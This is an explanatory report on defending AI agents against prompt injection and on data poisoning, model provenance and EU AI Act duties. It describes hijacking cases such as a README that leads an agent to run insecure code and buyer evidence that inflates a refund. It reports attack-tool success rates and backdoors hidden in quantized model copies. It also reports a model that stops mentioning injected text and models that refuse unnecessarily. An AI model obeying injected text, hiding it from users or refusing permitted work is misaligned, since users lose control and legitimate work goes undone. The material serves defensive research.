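| Attack success, AgentDojo, adaptive attacks | 800 | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Attack success, DTaP-Bench, fixed attacks | 1 | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks done | No attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

All the AgentDojo runs also repeated the user's request. Against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, attackers with 800 attempts succeeded in 89.1% of cases. This fell to 29.2% after the developers added the stronger attacks, and to 12.3% after they also switched to the new loss. The team found no noticeable loss of usefulness across nine benchmarks of tool use, instruction following, science and mathematics.

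Many of the attacks that still worked presented an extra action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, a README file listed insecure code as a requirement for passing the tests, and the agent wrote and ran it while making the repair the user had asked for. The agent completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP-Bench. Chen and colleagues trained the model to disregard instructions in untrusted text. They say that getting a model to follow such instructions only when they serve the user's request remains an open problem. Programmers need a model to do this when a README lists packages to install.

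Training models to resist prompt injection can cause problems that standard benchmarks miss. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with SecAlign training. When the user had asked only for a summary, it replied to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54.0% for the original Llama. When asked to report suspicious emails, the trained model flagged 54.6% of injections, while the original flagged 89.8%. Perhaps learning to ignore injected text also teaches a model not to mention it. Other models become too cautious. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark where agents must change their plans based on what they read, while GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. They attribute much of the gap to unnecessary refusals.

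### More attacks, but the same tricks

The data used to train defences has a quality problem too. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks were often easier to hijack than agents trained on a smaller one.

They used two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then used reinforcement learning to retrain the model separately on each collection, and tested both versions with three attacks not used in the training. Two of these attacks allowed about 250 attempts per task. At worst, attackers hijacked the version trained on PISmith's injections in 47.5% of tasks and the version trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

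There were only 40 test tasks, so these figures mean 19 and 11 hijacked tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the team chose tasks that simple attacks had already broken on the unprotected model. The pattern appeared in three of four setups, but in two of those three the gap was only one or two tasks. In the fourth setup, the larger collection did better by one task. The difference between 19 and 11 is large, but the other three differences could easily be chance.

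The proposed explanation is still plausible. An attack tool is rewarded for each success, so once it finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can reuse the trick on new tasks. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure variety in wording. RL-Hammer's developers report that their tool satisfied such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

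To test this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each injection redirected the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring techniques. They then had a language model score, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques accounted for unseen attacks. For Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's techniques leveled off early at about 0.2, and the score for PISmith's stopped improving after the first few rounds. The team's own tool, PIPETTE, earns an extra reward for new techniques, and its score reached about 0.6. Nobody has checked these scores against human judgments.

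PIPETTE's collection was the largest, with 8,299 injections, and training on it gave the lowest worst-case hijacking rate in all four setups, so more data was not harmful in itself. The important factor seems to be how many ways of misleading an agent the data covers, and neither the number of examples nor the variety of their wording measures that. Ordinary deduplication would not reveal narrow coverage either, because it misses attacks that have been reworded. A developer could instead group its attacks by technique and hold some techniques back for testing.

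### Limiting what the agent can do

The simplest limit is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The shop's agent, for example, would have no refund tool while it wrote a summary. But it is hard to know in advance what a task requires. In Russinovich's comparison, an automatic filter on tools stopped every attack but left the agent able to do only about a tenth of its ordinary work. A permitted tool can also be misused. *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a 2025 paper on defences for companies, points out that if an agent may send email, an injection can still make it send data out in a plausible email.

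Another limit is to ask the user before any risky action. Costa, Köpf and colleagues warn in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that frequent requests lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve without reading. A request would be easier to judge if it appeared only for actions that are hard to undo and named the amount, the recipient and the document that prompted it.

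More elaborate designs track where each piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, does this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program for the task.
2. When the program needs information from an untrusted document, a second model with no tools reads the document and returns a value, such as an email address.
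3. The software that runs the program tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a rule written in ordinary code checks the tags and allows or blocks the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting. An attacker's message in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives it, but it can make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The tag shows that the address came from the channel, so a rule can block the outgoing message. Bob's real address would have the same tag, so the rule would also block a message to him unless the user confirmed it.

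CaMeL applies its rules only when the program reaches a tool call, which may be after hours of work. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks every path through the program before it starts. If a path breaks a rule, such as one requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer, the extension returns that path to the planning model, which tries again. The method simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe programs.

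Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a similar system called FIDES. It labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may see it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources, so if Ana and Ben may read one file and Ben and Carl another, only Ben may read a summary of both. With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, but attacks got through when the rules were switched off, so separating the data is not enough on its own. The mechanism for hiding and revealing data lowered task completion by 6.3% even with the rules off. Some tasks remain awkward for any design of this kind. For example, if a user asks an agent to complete today's items on a to-do list, the list has to determine what the agent does.

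### Bending a task without giving an order

Most of these defenses assume that an attacker is trying to give the agent a new task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from November, tests attacks that change the result of the agent's existing task. In one case, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and refund the amount authorized in the order record, $899.99. The buyer's evidence includes reasons to pay $1,074.99 instead.

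A buyer who wants a refund of $1,074.99 can ask for it directly. But the buyer's evidence could also state that company policy adds $175 for repairs, that a smaller refund will trigger a chargeback, or that the authorized total is $1,074.99. Only the direct request has to be worded as an instruction. Zhang and colleagues therefore define an injection as text meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to make. Checking a source's reputation or whether sources agree doesn't address this, because the buyer is a proper source for what happened to the item but not for the size of the refund.

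The benchmark has 90 cases in office work, software maintenance and online sales. The team tried each of 1,433 attacks once on five models:

| Defense | All attacks | Attacks that state a goal | Attacks that misstate a fact | Ordinary tasks done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.0% | 15.0% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 12.7% | 18.9% | 98.7% |
| Repeating the request | 10.4% | 6.3% | 15.8% | 98.5% |
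| DRIFT (removes injections) | 6.6% | 2.4% | 12.1% | 98.0% |
| Progent (rules for tools) | 15.4% | 12.4% | 18.1% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS (checks evidence for actions) | 9.8% | 8.1% | 12.3% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Spotlighting and Progent had almost no effect on the problem. Progent's rules limit which tools an agent may use and what values it may pass to them, but the agent needs the refund tool to settle the dispute and can't know the right amount until it has read the records. DRIFT uses a language model to cut out text that conflicts with the user's request. In a close examination of two models, it fully removed about 80% of the attacks that stated a goal but only about 30% of those that misstated a fact or the meaning of a number.

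CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks but failed at most of the tasks, probably because few of them can be planned before the agent has read the documents. On AgentDojo, He and colleagues found a much smaller drop, with the completion rate for ordinary tasks falling from 61.9% to 57.7%. The design's usefulness therefore depends on the kind of work.

The comparison didn't include a defense that retrains the model, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that training helps against related attacks. In 481 DTaP-Bench cases where the injection's subject was close to the user's task, SecPO cut the attack success rate from 58.8% to 12.3%. But those injections included open requests, such as one for a wrong but plausible diagnosis.

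Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important value only from a source with authority to set it. In the dispute, the software would take the refund amount only from the order record, so the buyer's arguments could not change it. The developer would have to specify the right source for every such value, which is feasible for a refund tool but much harder for the text of an email.

### Guarantees and probabilities

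Detectors, marking and training make an attack less likely to work. Attackers still broke seven of 80 cases (8.8%) against SecPO within 800 attempts, and its developers warn that stronger attacks may do better. By contrast, a rule that blocks payments to any account number from an untrusted source checks only the tag, so it gives the same result however persuasive the text is and however many times an attacker tries.

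That guarantee covers only what the rule states. An agent that can't send money to a stranger can still give its user a false summary. The guarantee also depends on correct tags and software, and Chen and colleagues note that attackers have broken out of sandboxes that people believed were secure. Tags don't help when the instructions come from a source the developer trusts, as in the Alibaba Cloud case.

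Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed rule can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate actions. For example, an attacker can fake an approval email to fool an agent that acts on such emails, but an agent that never acts on them will ignore real approvals. The agent can avoid this problem by checking the approval against a trusted record, if one exists.

Developers can combine the two approaches, since training makes successful attacks rarer and limits reduce the damage from each one. If 20 malicious tickets fooled the shop's agent, a $50 cap on automatic refunds would keep the total loss to $1,000, and better training could lower the number of tickets that worked. But an employee would have to approve every larger refund, including legitimate ones.

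## Records of origin, standards and legal duties

Most of the checks in earlier sections examine the contents of a document or file. A developer can also keep provenance records, which show where material came from and whether it has changed since. These records are very good at exposing later changes, but they can't show that the material was sound when someone recorded it. Government guidance recommends them, and from December 2027 EU law will require the makers of some AI systems to take measures against poisoning. Neither the guidance nor the law sets a minimum share of poison that a check must catch.

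### What a hash check accepts and rejects

Suppose a dataset lists a web address whose page contains only the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". The dataset's maker downloads the page and computes its hash with SHA-256, a standard algorithm. The hash is 64 characters long and begins with d7a8fbb3. The dataset stores the address and the hash, but not the page.

A year later, after the page's owner has added a full stop, a developer's software downloads the page and computes the hash again. The new hash begins with ef537f25 and doesn't match the original, so the software discards the page. The NSA's data security guidance recommends that dataset makers attach a hash to every item and that download software discard anything that fails the check.

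The software can't tell why a page changed:

| What happened to the page | Hash | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Matches | Kept, correctly |
| The owner added a full stop | Differs | Discarded, although harmless |
| The antivirus vendor bought the expired domain and replaced the text | Differs | Discarded, correctly |
| The vendor's text was there before the maker computed the hash | Matches | Kept, although poisoned |

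Nobody knows a practical way to write a different page with the same SHA-256 hash, so studying the hash check doesn't help an attacker get a changed page past it. By contrast, an attacker who has studied a poison detector can often create poisoned data that it misses.

A dataset's maker could reduce the second kind of error by hashing only the extracted text, so that a new menu or advertisement would not change the hash. A page would still fail the check if someone corrected a spelling mistake in its text. Distributing the pages themselves would avoid the problem, but it takes far more storage and can raise copyright issues. Neither change helps with the case in the last row, which is the usual one when a comment is planted before the crawler arrives.

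Developers can also hash a whole snapshot of a corpus by hashing each file, putting the hashes in a list and hashing the list. Changing any file changes its entry in the list and therefore the final hash, so developers can later use that one short code to confirm that a corpus of billions of pages has not changed.

### Signatures, attestations and lists of components

A hash reveals tampering only if the attacker can't replace both the file and the hash. Someone who takes over the site that hosts a dataset could alter a file and publish a matching hash beside it. A digital signature makes this much harder. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the corresponding public key. To forge a signature, the attacker would have to steal the private key or take over the account that controls it.

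*Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore, a framework for signing software, and applies it to datasets and models. The signer attaches an attestation, a signed statement of how the file was made or signed. A transparency log keeps a public record of signatures, so a publisher can notice one that it didn't make. Miasma's poisoned packages carried valid attestations because the attackers had taken over the build system's credentials.

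A bill of materials lists the datasets, libraries and other parts that went into a model. If a public dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company with good lists can quickly find which of its models used it, though the lists don't prevent the attack. The NSA recommends keeping a signed ledger of data changes that people can add to but not rewrite, with each revision signed by whoever made it. That would let an investigator trace a bad example to the account that added it.

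A publisher can sign a clean dataset and sign a model, but the signatures don't prove that it trained the model on only that dataset. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that there is not yet an efficient way to bind a model to its training data cryptographically. An outsider could repeat the training and compare the results, but that would take about as much computation as the original training, and small numerical differences between machines would probably produce different weights even from the same data.

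### Signed models and the copies people run

Many people who run open models on their own computers use a quantized copy, in which each weight is rounded to a few bits to save memory. A third party often makes the copy, so the original developer's signature doesn't cover it. The third party can sign the copy, but that signature doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the signer may have added one.

An outsider could check the copy by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, describe the conversion as

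Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Here Q is the quantized copy, W is the full-precision weights, and θ is the recipe for rounding them. C is calibration data that helps decide which weights need the most accuracy, and M covers the tokenizer and other parts. E is the software and hardware that did the conversion. It can change the stored numbers because processors and compilers round intermediate results slightly differently.

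In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, a common format for quantized models. Two had no usable file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything an outsider would need to reproduce a file exactly. This is partly because the format has no field for one of the necessary details. Still, the weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the repositories.

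The files can be reproduced in principle. In a trial with four of the repositories, researchers could not reproduce any of the files in the popular 4-bit format from the published information alone. Once they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight quantized files matched exactly on x86 processors and five of eight on Arm processors. One compiler setting made the output identical on every machine they tested and worsened the model's perplexity by only 0.06%. For comparison, Debian, a Linux operating system, can reproduce over 96% of its packages in its own tests after a decade of work. Model publishers could probably improve quickly if the format recorded the missing settings.

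When a model can't be reproduced exactly, an attacker can hide changes among the normal differences between machines. In Liu and Tsai's tests, scattered changes could go unnoticed in up to about 0.2% of the weights, and their statistical check did not detect a targeted edit.

Even an exact match shows only that the copy came from the stated weights. If those weights contain a backdoor, a faithful copy will probably contain it too. An attacker can also design weights that misbehave only after quantization, and the quantized copy would still match.

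### What official guidance asks for

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced the data security guidance on May 22, 2025. Its *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defense contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance, which is voluntary.

Some of the recommendations are precise. If a training database fails its certificate check, for example, the developer should stop the training run and audit the database. Others are weaker than they seem. NSA suggests that buyers require a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from "known compromised data". Because this covers only known problems, a supplier that had never looked for poisoned data could truthfully sign one. The agencies call filtering a "best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe exact methods. Ideally, they would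 like developers to provide test results showing that their filters work, but they don't specify a test.

They also advise organizations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't examine it properly. A hospital training a small model could follow this advice. A company that wants a general chatbot almost certainly can't, because even if it buys a model instead of training one, the model's developer probably used such data.

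The guidance recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' results, published later in 2025, suggest that this is not a reliable defense, because the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the corpus.

NIST's catalogue of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives developers, testers and regulators common names for the attacks. It classifies them by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and pairs each class with defenses and their limitations, according to the OECD's policy database. The March 2025 edition updated the material on generative AI, including agents and supply chain attacks. It also has a new index, which Vassilev said in a presentation would help companies build products that check compliance. NIST has since noted an error to correct in a future update.

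OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for LLM applications has separate entries for prompt injection, supply chain weaknesses, and data and model poisoning. The MITRE ATLAS list groups attack techniques, including poisoning and prompt injection, by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality has parts on measurement, management, processes and governance. *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, July 2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, lists the series as published, but lists a separate standard on the quality of generative AI's output as still in development.

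The 5259 measures can help a developer find missing fields or wrong labels, but they are poorly suited to detecting rare poison. In the earlier example, 250 of 100 million documents were poisoned. Even an inspector who recognized every one as an error would find the corpus 99.99975% free of errors. A developer could reasonably accept that figure if the errors were accidental, but not if they were poison.

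### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties on data quality (Article 10) and data poisoning (Article 15) for high-risk systems. These include AI used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III) and AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). A company that sells a tool for scoring CVs would have to comply, but the provider of a general chatbot that recommends antivirus programs normally would not. Separate rules cover general-purpose models.

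Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the company must manage its training, validation and testing data as suits the system's purpose. It must consider where the data came from, how people labeled and cleaned it, what is missing and whether the data could lead to discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The article does not mention poisoning. If the system involves no training, only the testing data has to meet these requirements.

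The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company's defenses must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of the training data or pretrained components. They must also address inputs designed to make the model err. A CV with a hidden instruction to approve the candidate would seem to count as such an input, although the article doesn't mention prompt injection.

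These duties were due to start for Annex III systems on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment came into force that delayed them. The new dates, in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), are:

| System | Start date |
| --- | --- |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
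| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | August 2, 2030, at the latest |

Other systems already on the market before their start date must comply only if their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore start selling its CV tool in November 2027 and never become subject to either article, as long as it didn't significantly change the tool's design or intend it for public authorities.

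The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give late technical standards as one reason for the changes. These standards matter because the AI Act's articles leave much undefined. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, criticize the vague terms in Article 15 and point out that it leaves measurement to later standards and benchmarks. Once the EU has formally cited a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

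The first such citation for high-risk AI came in October 2026 (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026), but the cited standard covers quality management in general. In July, the standards on datasets and on AI cybersecurity were still drafts. The dataset draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*, defines measures of completeness, correctness and similar qualities. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025) outlined a version with clauses on poisoned data and poisoned labels, both of which refer to the cybersecurity standard.

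That standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is the most specific of these documents on poisoning. The two European standards bodies sent it out for comment in May 2026 and list a publication date of January 2027. It has clauses on preventing, detecting and recovering from poisoning, on testing resistance to it, and on acceptance criteria. The clauses on resistance testing and acceptance criteria are each less than a page long, which leaves little room for thresholds for different models and attacks. When a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a company can use another measure if it justifies the choice in its documentation.

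The first edition may keep weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out. Under the procedure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets enough support during consultation can skip the final vote, and the committee addresses the comments in the next version.

Some products can also meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The first standard for that law appeared only on November 18, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

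### Procedures and measured results

These documents mostly require procedures. A company can show that it has a data policy, a list of sources, signed files and a plan for responding to attacks without finding out how much poisoned data its checks would catch. Article 15 requires the company to state its system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but it doesn't require a figure for resistance to poisoning. It also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks, mentioning accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity.

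A fixed threshold could be out of date within a year, and a company could tune its filters to whichever attacks the official test used. The right threshold also depends on the system, since a poisoned medical device can do more harm than a poisoned shopping assistant. But without any measurement, a buyer cannot compare two suppliers that have completed the same paperwork.

There is little evidence that the procedures work in practice. Nobody can yet judge compliance with Articles 10 and 15, because the duties haven't started. Carlini and colleagues found that dataset makers have only partly adopted hashes. Liu and Tsai's count of 198 repositories is the best measurement of current practice, but it covers only one kind of model file.

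A regulator could ask for a test result without setting a universal pass mark. The developer would plant 250 marked documents in a copy of its corpus, run its normal checks, and report how many of them remained and how much clean data the checks removed. An outside tester should write the planted documents, so that the developer can't tune its filters to them, and should include some that read like ordinary prose. For an agent, the company would report the attack success rate on its own tasks and the number of attempts.
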